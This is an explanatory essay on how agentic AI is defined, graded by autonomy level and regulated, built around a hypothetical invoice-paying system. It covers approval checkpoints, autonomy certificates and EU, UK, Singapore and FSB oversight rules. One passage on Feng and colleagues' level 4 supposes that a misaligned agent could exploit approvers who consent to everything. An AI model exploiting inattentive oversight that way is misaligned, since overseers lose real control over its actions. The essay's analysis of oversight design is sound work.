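Some companies use "agentic AI" for a property of the model itself. Zencoder, which sells coding tools, calls it a "capability layer" in *Agentic AI vs AI Agents*, with ingredients that are in the model whether or not a developer builds an agent with them. An AI agent adds a role, a stable set of tools and permissions. This reverses the multi-agent sense used by Sapkota and colleagues, because agentic AI becomes an ingredient of every agent rather than a system made up of agents.

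ISACA, a professional association for auditors and others who oversee information technology, calls agentic AI both an "umbrella technology" that can integrate many agents and a form of AI with genuine agency. It considers an ordinary chatbot an agent without agency. ISACA first says that agentic AI can set its own goals, but then explains that such systems pursue high-level objectives set by humans. The second statement is more useful. ISACA adds that "autonomous" implies only that a system can act within set limits without step-by-step guidance, not that it is independent of people.

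When "agentic AI" refers to a class of technology, a buyer can't tell from the term how much is left to people. A supplier who offers "agentic AI for invoices" could deliver version C, which leaves people 1,000 approvals a month, or version D, which leaves them 50.

### Agentic AI as a way of deploying a model

The same language model can answer questions in one product and act in another. Darous comes close to defining agentic AI by this difference. In his account, a conversational agent can act on its surroundings once someone connects it to tools.

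Suppose an employee of the invoice firm pastes an invoice and an order into a chat window and asks whether they match. The model answers "yes", and the employee logs in to the bank and pays. Later the firm gives the same model access to its accounts, at first only to read them, then to prepare payments for an employee to release, and finally to send payments of up to €500 by itself. Nobody has trained a new model or added a second agent. But a mistaken "yes", which was harmless in the chat window until the employee acted on it, can now lead to a payment before anyone reads it.

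A firm can make such a change in its settings without announcing that it has bought a new kind of AI. Someone who wants to know what people still decide should therefore ask about permissions and approvals, not the model. Official definitions often make this difficult. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which examines eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks alongside six developers' architectures, finds that legal definitions consistently confuse what a model can do with the architecture of the system around it.

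Permission to act isn't enough to define agentic AI, though. Version B pays 950 invoices a month without approval, but the code, not the model, determines when. A bank's standing order moves money every month with no AI involved. The deployment sense works only if the model's choices determine which permitted action happens, so it relies on the engineers' distinction between code-directed and model-directed systems and adds permissions to it.

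### The objection from research on multi-agent systems

Researchers were studying groups of cooperating agents long before anyone called them agentic AI. Botti, who considers the term largely a buzzword, examines a smart home with agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances, much like the one in Sapkota and colleagues' article. He finds that the term "multi-agent system" already covers everything in it. The newer word "multiagentic" annoys him even more, since "multi-agent" is already an adjective.

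He fears that newcomers will repeat a substantial body of older work. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents began issuing standards for messages between agents in 1996. He writes that by 2010 researchers had partly solved problems of coordination, negotiation and trust between agents that act for different people. Sapkota and colleagues discuss this older literature, but they date the term "AI agent" to 1998, three years after Wooldridge and Jennings reported on the disagreements over what an agent was.

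The best reply is that the components have changed, even if the arrangement hasn't. Botti himself grants that a language model can handle instructions for which an older agent had no plan. Haque and colleagues use this difference to distinguish agentic AI from traditional multi-agent systems, which follow programmed rules and strict protocols. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), which compares the two generations, is more cautious. It says that the newer agents "are claimed to" reason about goals and calls their use in groups a "semi-practical reality".

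Dignum and Dignum describe a problem this flexibility causes. Suppose a person wants to avoid a visitor and has a software agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The person wants an answer only if the host's agent already has one, because it would be embarrassing if that agent contacted the visitor to find out and explained who was asking. Traditional systems use one type of message to ask what an agent already knows and another to ask it to find out, so the receiving agent can tell the requests apart. Agents that communicate in ordinary language have to infer which one the sender meant.

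So the reply gives a reason to distinguish new agents from old ones, but no reason to call a group of agents "agentic AI" and a single one an "AI agent". Botti is right that "multi-agent system" is the clearer name, because it refers to the number of agents and implies nothing about their independence from people. But using that name doesn't give new systems the guarantees that the old ones had. Dignum and Dignum suggest starting from a traditional agent and using a language model only for particular parts, with the agent checking that each result is as expected. This would give up some of the flexibility that made the newer systems attractive.

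### More agents and the work left to people

Definitions in the multi-agent sense often come with a promise of less work for people. Workday, for example, writes that agentic AI reduces the oversight people must provide and escalates only when a case needs judgment. Adding agents doesn't by itself reduce oversight. Suppose version E has three agents. The first reads the invoice and passes the details to the second, which searches the correspondence with the supplier and passes its findings to the third, which compares everything with the order. If an employee has to approve both handovers and then the payment, 1,000 invoices require 3,000 approvals. With a single agent, version C requires 1,000 and version D requires 50.

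Sapkota and colleagues' own examples support the same conclusion. In their intensive care unit, separate agents analyse vital signs, summarise the patient's history and propose treatment, and a coordinator refers conflicts to a person. Their group of cybersecurity agents recommends actions to human analysts. Their single-agent example is a drone that inspects an orchard and triggers a response to diseased fruit without human involvement. The stakes explain these differences in human involvement better than the number of agents does.

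Approving a handover is harder than it looks, because the next agent, and often the employee, receives a conclusion without the material behind it. Suppose this time that the supplier who invoiced €5,200 on an order of €5,000 had emailed that a €200 freight charge would apply only to express delivery, which the firm never requested. The correspondence agent overlooks the condition and reports a €200 freight charge. The matching agent adds €200 to the order and finds that the amounts agree. The employee then sees a payment request for a matched invoice. A single agent could misread the same email, but the employee could find it in the same history as the payment request. In version E, the email may be in the history of an agent two handovers back.

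The employee may also take the two agents' agreement on the €200 as confirmation, even though the second agent relied entirely on the first. Sapkota and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a verification agent approves false information and every later agent builds on it.

If one agent produces a bad result, others may act on it, and the user may notice only many steps later. Dignum and Dignum point out that someone then has to work out which actions depended on the error and undo them. They argue that an agent that can't find a suitable action is often less trouble, because it asks the user at once and leaves nothing to undo.

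The difficulty also depends on how the agents communicate. If three agents exchange messages only with a coordinator, there are three channels to check. If all four can message one another, there are six (4 × 3 / 2). With ten participants, there are 9 channels if all messages go through the coordinator and 45 if everyone can message everyone else. A central coordinator therefore keeps the record simpler, although an error in its instructions can affect every agent below it.

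Using several agents can make some controls easier. The firm can give the payment tool to only one agent, so that an error by another agent can't directly cause a payment. It can also require each agent to attach the original document to its findings. A record of delegated permissions, like the one Milosevic and Rabhi propose, would show whether the correspondence agent was allowed to change the expected amount. The employee would still have to open the supplier's email to see that the €200 wasn't due.

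## Definitions by degree: scales of agency and of the person's role

The definitions so far sort systems into kinds. Other writers think no line separates agents from other systems, and that people should ask how far a system has certain properties. Andrew Ng preferred the word "agentic" for a similar reason, because it allows degrees. Some of the resulting scales grade the system, while others grade the person's part in its work. If the invoice firm installs a better model and the employee's job stays the same, the software may get a higher grade on a scale of the system's properties. Its grade on a scale of the person's role should change only when the job changes.

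### Agenticness: a threshold and five dimensions

Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for defining agency by degree. Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI defined "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision. *AI Agents and Agentic AI* (2025) explains that Shavit and colleagues treated agenticness as a spectrum and kept the name "agentic AI systems" for its high end. Chan and colleagues, who wrote about the harms of such systems, also used four dimensions, including how directly a system affects the world and how far ahead it plans.

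Bent builds on both papers in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*. She also uses "agenticness", and avoids "agency" because philosophers use that word for a capacity to act intentionally. Her scale still begins with a line. To count as an agent at all, a system must change its environment in a lasting and observable way, pursue a goal through several planned steps, and keep a record of its environment that persists between interactions. A system that meets all three requirements then gets a grade of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions:

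- **environmental interaction:** from a fixed set of actions to new combinations of tools in unfamiliar surroundings;
- **goal-directed behaviour:** from one narrow goal to forming abstract goals and revising them;
- **temporal coherence:** from short-term memory to several layers of memory covering months of work;
- **learning and adaptation:** from occasional retraining to continuous learning;
- **autonomy:** from prepared responses to known errors to working out a recovery from new ones.

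Temporal coherence is Bent's own addition. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) compares the attributes that different authors give to agentic AI and finds this one only in her work.

Two of her worked examples are a standard robot vacuum cleaner and a language-model personal assistant that books travel and makes calls for its user.

| Dimension | Vacuum cleaner | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|
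| Environmental interaction | Threshold | Intermediate |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Threshold | Intermediate |
| Temporal coherence | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Learning and adaptation | Weakest dimension; cannot improve with experience | Threshold |
| Autonomy | Intermediate | Intermediate |

The vacuum cleaner and the assistant have the same grade for autonomy, although the vacuum cleaner finishes the floor and returns to its charger alone, while the assistant asks its user to confirm significant decisions. They can share a grade because Bent's "autonomy" covers both working without guidance and coping with errors. Coping with errors is closer to capability, so the grade is a poor guide to how often a person has to confirm a decision.

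She also applies the threshold unevenly. Learning is not among the three requirements, yet she excludes static expert systems partly because they do not learn. The vacuum cleaner cannot learn from experience either, but she counts it as an agent.

Version D of the invoice software pays suppliers and plans its steps, but its program starts a new history for every invoice, so whether it meets the third requirement depends on what counts as an "interaction". If each tool call is an interaction, the record persists from one interaction to the next and the software is an agent. If an interaction is a whole invoice, it is not an agent, though the firm could make it one by letting the model keep notes between invoices, and the employee would still see the same 50 exceptions.

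Bent graded her examples by judgement and asked for proper measurements. Lassiter and Bent have since collected metrics for each dimension, some of which concern people's work directly. The *human intervention rate* is how often a supervisor has to approve, undo or otherwise correct an action. It is 100% for version C, where an employee approves all 1,000 invoices, and 5% for version D. If each invoice takes six steps, the rates per step are 16.7% and 0.8%. Its weakness is that it counts planned approvals and repairs alike, so version D would also score 5% if it had no exception triggers and staff had to reverse 50 wrong payments.

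Another of the metrics compares the sequence of actions in repeated runs of a task. For each pair of runs, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divides by the length of the longer sequence. The consistency score is 1 minus the average of these results over all pairs. For example, one run might look up an order, check the bank details and pay, while another checks the bank details, looks up the order and pays. Two substitutions turn one sequence into the other, so the score is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The first run also scores 1/3 when compared with one that looks up the order, pays and only then checks the bank details, although paying before the check could send money to a thief, while swapping the first two steps is harmless.

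### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, profile each system on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their examples are the Go-playing program AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and Waymo's self-driving car. They grade systems this way because rules that treat all agents alike would burden harmless ones or leave dangerous ones with too little oversight.

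Autonomy runs from A.0, where a system can act only as its principal (the person or body it acts for) dictates, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4 it handles everything in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in all others. Version C is roughly A.3 and version D is A.4. Version B also fits A.4, even though code directs it, because the levels concern oversight, not what chooses the next step. Because the principal would lose control at A.5, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't consider it desirable unless the system is strictly contained, reliably aligned with what people want, and limited in what it can do.

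Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and affect it. It depends on how much the system can change and on where it acts:

| Where the system acts | Can only observe | Limited impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Environment mediated by people | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical environment | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

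In a mediated environment, the system can affect the world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. Version C's payments fit this row because an employee has to release each one. Version D's routine payments don't fit any row, because no person releases them, the money is real, and the model handles no physical object. This gap is awkward because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate efficacy with the difference between recommending trades and executing trades worth millions. They call the matrix initial guidance, however, and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

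Under the matrix, a single checkpoint can also lower both autonomy and efficacy, so the two dimensions are not fully independent. Requiring approval before every payment lowers the system's autonomy, and it also lowers efficacy because it moves the payments into the mediated row.

Goal complexity rises from a single goal that the system can pursue directly to open-ended goals that it generates itself. Generality rises from mastery of one task to mastery of every human cognitive task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel never define "mastery", as Lassiter and Bent point out, so a firm whose software gets 95% of invoices right can't tell whether the software has reached even the lowest level of generality.

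### Older scales of the person's role

Scales of the person's role long predate language models. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation for remote-controlled underwater work. At the lowest level, a person makes and carries out every decision. At the highest, as *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, the computer acts by itself and informs the person only if it decides to. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces present-day autonomy levels to this scale.

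In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea by grading four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This suits version C well, because the model gathers and analyses the information and proposes a payment with hardly any help, but the money moves only when the employee agrees. A single grade for the whole system would have to average the four functions or ignore some of them.

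Car engineers later defined six levels of driving automation, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted for their levels A.0 to A.5. Morris and colleagues (2023) instead graded the AI's role, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. The terms "consultant" and "collaborator" now cause confusion because the best-known recent scale uses them for the person, so that a "consultant" is someone the AI consults.

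### Five roles for the user

That scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper describes the same agent at five levels. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents on the user's computer, and the user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

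At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans and directs all the work. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. The main control is that it acts only when the user invokes it or accepts its suggestion. Feng and colleagues compare this level with Microsoft Copilot and recommend the level for high-stakes expert work. They leave open how the agent can recognise and stop at choices that depend on the user's preferences, such as which sources to trust.

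At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who shares both the planning and the work with the agent. In the example, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, then hands over the reading of reports but keeps the data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent reports the problem and the user decides to skip it. The user needs a view of the agent's progress, a document that both can edit, and a way to take over at any time. How an agent should respond when the user takes over is unresolved, as is how a new user learns which tasks to delegate.

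At level 3 the agent takes the lead and the user becomes a *consultant*. The user can comment, pause the work and request changes, but may be unable to edit the output or take control directly. For instance, if the user wants to see the research questions before any data analysis, the agent removes the analysis step and produces a new plan. A good level 3 agent needs to ask at the right times and ask questions that the particular user can answer. Feng and colleagues don't settle how the agent should handle a requested change that forces a series of others.

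The *approver* at level 4 is involved only when the agent lacks a password, has failed, or needs consent for a consequential action. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval. The agent displays its plan without inviting comments. Later it asks for a key to an analysis tool and proposes a bullet-pointed report for the user to accept or reject. A level 3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report. The open problems are more serious at this level. Approvers may stop paying attention and consent to everything, which a misaligned agent (one with aims contrary to its user's) could exploit. The agent may also fail to recognise which actions are consequential.

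An *observer*, at level 5, has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch. The agent overcomes every obstacle by itself and delivers a finished report with figures and analysis. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they think this level might be justified where the agent works in a sealed environment, or where the material is so complex that people's corrections would make the result worse. What the logs should show and how the switch should work remain open questions.

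Feng and colleagues define a "user" as whoever makes the initial request and allow this to be another AI, which weakens the whole scale as a guide to human involvement. In version E, the coordinating model is the user of the agents below it. A level 4 agent could therefore get every approval it needs without any person taking part.

### Autonomy as a design choice, and certificates for it

Feng and colleagues argue, using one agent as an example throughout, that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability and from the environment. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define broadly as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. For example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background.

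The claim is convincing for lowering an agent's autonomy, since a developer can always add a checkpoint. But removing the checkpoints from an unreliable agent produces a level 5 agent that nobody should use, so capability limits which levels are sensible even though it doesn't determine the level.

Customers would also need a way to verify a developer's choice of level. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. An outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the non-profit METR, would run private tests and then issue the certificate or ask for a revised case. A new tool or environment would require a renewal, because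 either can change when the agent involves its user.

Other developers could read the certificate before combining agents. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for someone to assign the work, and a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

The test that Feng and colleagues suggest for assigning levels doesn't fully separate autonomy from capability, however, because it measures how much help the agent needs as well as how much its design gives people to do. Testers first run the agent without a user. If it reaches the required success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, they add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds. Suppose the required rate is 90%, and version D settles 85% of test invoices alone and 93% with approvals, which makes it a level 4 agent. If the firm then installs a better model that settles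 92% alone, the software moves to level 5, even though its exception triggers are the same and the employee still receives the same cases. Feng and colleagues present the test as an early idea, and inspecting the triggers would partly solve the problem.

### What "leads" means in Anthropic's index

Anthropic applied a scale of this type to its own work in September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index uses levels from the research organisation Epoch AI, which run from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains the two levels that matter most for the results. At AL3, where the AI "collaborates", it can do large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, where it "leads", it can complete most of a task from start to finish on a high-level prompt, while a person supervises.

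By this measure, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so collaboration accounted for more than 64%. None of the measured work reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that at AL5 an AI system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without people.

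"Leads" therefore implies less here than it might in ordinary English. The leader of a project often decides what the project is, but at AL4 a person still gives the prompt. The definition is vague about the supervision that follows, so the person could be either a consultant or an approver, as Feng and colleagues define those roles.

Unusually, the method grades tasks rather than the system. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

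Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. A grader that overrates Claude's work would inflate the figures for both February and August, so the rise is probably more informative than the 26%, if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

### One system at several levels

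One objection to all these scales is that a system can change level within a task. Version D pays one invoice without involving anyone and stops for the employee on the next. Even on a single invoice, it might search the correspondence on its own, ask the employee about a freight charge and then wait for approval.

Hasan and colleagues accept this and make the level depend on the situation:

AutonomyLevel = f(Task, Context, CollaborationPattern)

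The context includes regulation and the stage of the project. The collaboration pattern covers how the participants work together and who makes the decisions. Within each situation, the level depends on whether the system is allowed to carry out a task, divide it into subtasks, start new tasks, or change the working arrangement. The formula lists the relevant factors but gives no way to calculate a result, so it is closer to a checklist than a measurement. It does explain why the same software can need approval in a regulated project but not in a prototype.

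Hasan and colleagues also label their levels AL0 to AL4, but their AL4 differs from Anthropic's. Their AL4 system can reorganise the collaboration, including who takes part. Anthropic's AL4 starts from a person's prompt and doesn't require this ability. It may be closer to Hasan and colleagues' AL3, where the system divides up its assigned work but leaves critical decisions to people.

Anthropic's index and Feng and colleagues' certificates avoid the problem in two other ways. The index grades each type of task separately, which gives a fuller picture but requires many ratings. A certificate gives only the maximum level, which is simpler for a buyer but shows little about everyday work.

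Systems at the same level can also differ greatly. Feng and colleagues define an AI agent broadly enough to include all five versions of the invoice software, since each contains a model and takes actions. In all five, the employee only approves payments or deals with exceptions, so all five are level 4, whether the employee handles 1,000 approvals a month or 50.

Scoring a system on several dimensions helps, but averaging the scores can hide a high risk on one of them. Liu and colleagues score systems from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including human supervision, access to data and the ability to undo actions. A system with eleven 1s and one 3 averages about 1.17, which looks safe. They therefore add a "critical dimension" rule that puts any system with a 3 in the high-risk tier.

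Under the published rules, a system's tier depends on its highest score, not its average. A system is low-risk only if every score is 1, and any 2 makes it at least medium-risk. A separate rule makes any system with level 5 autonomy high-risk. This approach is cautious, and it prevents a good score from cancelling out a bad one. But "full transaction execution authority" scores 3, so version D is high-risk however well its exception triggers work.

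### When someone needs a yes or no

Degrees are inconvenient for law and procurement, where an official has to decide whether a duty applies and a buyer has to accept or reject a product. The usual solution is to set cut-offs on the scale. Liu and colleagues put levels 1 and 2 of Feng and colleagues' scale in a low-risk tier, levels 3 and 4 in a medium-risk tier and level 5 in a high-risk tier, with stricter controls for each higher tier. A buyer could use certificates in the same way, by refusing any agent certified above level 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point to self-driving cars, where regulators already tailor their guidance to the level of automation.

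This brings back a dividing line, which the scales were supposed to replace, though perhaps a more useful one. It is easier for an inspector to check whether a user can take control of an agent, one of the main differences between levels 2 and 3, than to decide whether the software is "really" an agent.

But a cut-off also gives developers a reason to design agents that fall just below it. Adding one approval to a level 5 agent makes it a level 4 agent, and in Liu and colleagues' scheme this could lower its tier from high to medium if none of its other scores is a 3. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that can earn revenue after one simple approval carries a similar risk to one that needs none. A buyer can guard against this by including the required approvals in the contract alongside the level. For example, the contract could require an employee to release any payment to a changed bank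 account.

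## How regulators define agents and what they ask of people

The European Union and the United Kingdom apply laws written for AI systems and automated decisions in general, and neither has a separate legal category for agents. Singapore has written guidance specifically for agentic AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, includes advice on agents in its guidance for banks and other financial firms. The EU and UK laws are binding, but the duties they impose depend mostly on what a system is used for. The guidance from Singapore and the FSB is voluntary and goes into more detail about particular actions, such as payments.

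### The EU AI Act treats agents as AI systems

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not define "agent". Article 3 defines an *AI system* as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce results that can affect the physical world or a digital one. These results may be predictions, recommendations, decisions or new content. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, which answers questions about the law, does not treat agents as a separate category. An agent falls under the Act if it meets this general definition.

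The word "infer" matters most in the definition, because the Act's introductory recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. All five versions of the invoice software use a language model to read invoices, so all five are AI systems, including the two in which program code fixes every step. The autonomy requirement changes little, because the recitals call for only some independence from human involvement. Version A meets it even though an employee approves every payment, because nobody guides the model as it extracts the amount.

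The engineers' distinction between code-directed and model-directed systems therefore has no direct effect on a system's legal class, which depends far more on how the system is used. The Act imposes its strictest duties, short of outright bans, on *high-risk* systems, and an annex lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and assessing people's creditworthiness. Paying suppliers is not on the list, but version D would become high-risk if the firm adapted it to handle job applications. The model would read each application, look up whatever it needed, reject or invite the candidate, and refer unusual cases to a recruiter. A code-directed version that ranked the same candidates through a fixed sequence of steps would also be high-risk.

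Classifying systems by use is harder when an agent has no particular use. The classification depends on the system's *intended purpose*, which its provider (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market) specifies. A provider might sell an agent for general office work, and a manager might then tell it to sort 300 applications. Under Article 25, a business that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The manager's employer could then be responsible for the technical design of software it didn't build because of that one instruction. This rule prevents providers and their customers from avoiding the law through vague product descriptions, but it suits businesses that deliberately repurpose a product better than those whose staff improvise.

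### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
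- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Businesses that use a high-risk system have a matching duty under Article 26 to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work.

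These rules generally don't require a person to approve each decision in advance. A recruiter who supervises the system and can step in may be enough, which is closer to a human on the loop than in the loop. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control.

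Article 14's list fits systems that recommend better than systems that act. A recruiter can disregard a low score, but once an agent has sent a rejection email, the recruiter has to write again to reverse the decision, and by then another candidate may have the job. For the power to override to have any effect, the provider will probably have to make the agent wait for approval before taking such actions, although Article 14 doesn't specify this. The stop button raises a similar problem, because an agent halted after inviting half the suitable candidates may not be in a safe state.

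These duties do not apply yet, although the Act's definitions have applied since February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant has to rely mainly on other laws, including data protection law.

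### When a decision is "solely automated"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people not to have software alone make a decision about them if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's recitals is online recruitment without human intervention. The article rarely applies to supplier invoices, because most come from companies, but it might apply if the software refused to pay a self-employed designer.

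An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an employer cannot avoid the article just by having someone click "confirm". Human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

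Suppose the recruitment agent handles 1,000 applications, rejects 950 by itself and refers 50 to a recruiter. The 950 rejections are solely automated because nobody took part in them, however carefully the recruiter studies the other 50. An exception trigger therefore protects only the people whose cases set it off.

If the recruiter has to confirm all 1,000 outcomes and does so in an eight-hour day without a break, each gets 28.8 seconds. The recruiter may have full authority to overrule the agent, but could hardly consider all the relevant data in that time. The decisions might therefore still count as solely automated, even though the system has a checkpoint before each one. The legal test makes the quality of the review relevant, but evidence is needed to show whether reviewers with more time do better.

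In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the test to earlier stages of a decision, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA scored a person's ability to repay, and a bank used the score to decide on a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, even though the bank made the final decision.

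This is important for multi-agent systems. If the invoice firm's version E were adapted for recruitment, one agent might score candidates, a second might write summaries based on the scores, and a recruiter might approve the resulting shortlist. If the recruiter nearly always follows the scores, the decisive step may be the scoring, two handovers before the approval. An employer therefore has to know how much each agent's output influences the result, and can't rely on the final approval alone.

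The UK has changed the consequences of the test more than the test itself. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended UK data protection law, and the new rules have been in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). The government can add detail through regulations.

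UK organisations no longer need one of the EU's three grounds for most decisions of this kind. The tighter restrictions now mainly cover decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. For other significant decisions, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. So a British employer may be able to let an agent reject 950 applicants without human involvement, provided that each applicant can obtain human intervention afterwards. An employer in the EU must first show that one of the three grounds applies.

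The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. It explores where the technology may lead and is not formal guidance. The ICO says organisations are responsible for the data protection compliance of any agentic AI they develop or use. It also warns that they may define the purposes of processing too broadly in order to leave room for open-ended tasks. A purpose such as "help with recruitment" could permit a model to look at almost anything about a candidate.

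### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written guidance specifically for AI agents. According to Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, IMDA launched the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 and based it on a more general one from 2020. The framework recommends technical and organisational measures and holds people ultimately accountable.

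According to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*, the IMDA defines agentic AI as systems that can plan and execute sequences of actions to complete goals set by a user. The invoice firm's model-directed versions C, D and E fit this definition, but versions A and B probably don't, because a programmer planned their steps. The definition doesn't depend on the number of agents or on whether a person approves their actions, so a firm can't take a system outside the framework by adding an approval step.

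The framework groups its advice to organisations under four headings: assessing and limiting the risks beforehand, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling end users to act responsibly. Before deploying an agent, organisations should consider what data and tools it can reach, whether its actions are reversible, and how much freedom it has to decide how to proceed. OpenAI gives engineers similar advice about rating each tool, but in the framework the result also helps determine how much human involvement to require.

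The IMDA describes several degrees of human involvement. A person may direct and approve each step, approve only the significant ones, approve only critical steps and failures, or observe without approving anything and check the record later. Versions C and D of the invoice software fall between the first and last of these, with D leaving more to the agent. The scale is close to the one Feng and colleagues propose, but the IMDA also advises on when to require approval. It suggests checkpoints for high-stakes and irreversible actions, including payments and outgoing messages, and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its task.

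Version C has no checkpoint for messages to suppliers. The IMDA's advice supports adding one, or at least a rule about which messages need approval, because a sent message is hard to take back.

The IMDA published version 1.5 of its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 20 May 2026, four months after the previous version. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new practices and case studies cover multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias, among other subjects. Some of the additions came from companies, including the law firm Rajah & Tann, which published *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. Such contributions keep the guidance practical, but they also mean that firms help write the guidance meant for them, which is easier to accept when the guidance is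 voluntary than it would be in law.

### The Financial Stability Board's draft of June 2026

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft of 10 June, sets out 12 practices for financial institutions. The practices are a "menu", not an international standard, and institutions that adopt them must still follow local law.

Its glossary defines agentic AI as systems "designed to autonomously perform complex and extended tasks", often deciding and acting with limited human oversight. Its general definition of AI is almost identical to the EU AI Act's, since both derive from the OECD's. The glossary has no entry for "AI agent", but elsewhere the draft describes agents as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex high-level goals independently.

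The draft includes limited oversight in its definition, which is awkward because it also recommends more oversight. If a bank used version C and an employee approved every payment, the bank could argue that the system is not agentic AI and that the advice on agents doesn't apply. The word "often" in the definition makes this argument weak, but a definition based on what the model can do, like Singapore's, avoids it.

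Under section 3.7, human oversight is effective if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The first two conditions resemble the European test of meaningful involvement. The third is a useful addition, because an employee whose bonus depends on clearing 1,000 cases a day has a reason to agree with the agent, even with full authority to refuse. The FSB therefore suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. It also suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes.

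The draft lists six common forms of oversight:

| Form | What it means in the draft |
|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves all decisions made by AI |
| AI-in-the-loop | AI helps people monitor, for example by sending alerts |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person intervenes periodically or only where necessary |
| Human-in-command | People set the system's limits and degree of autonomy, and manage its overall impact |
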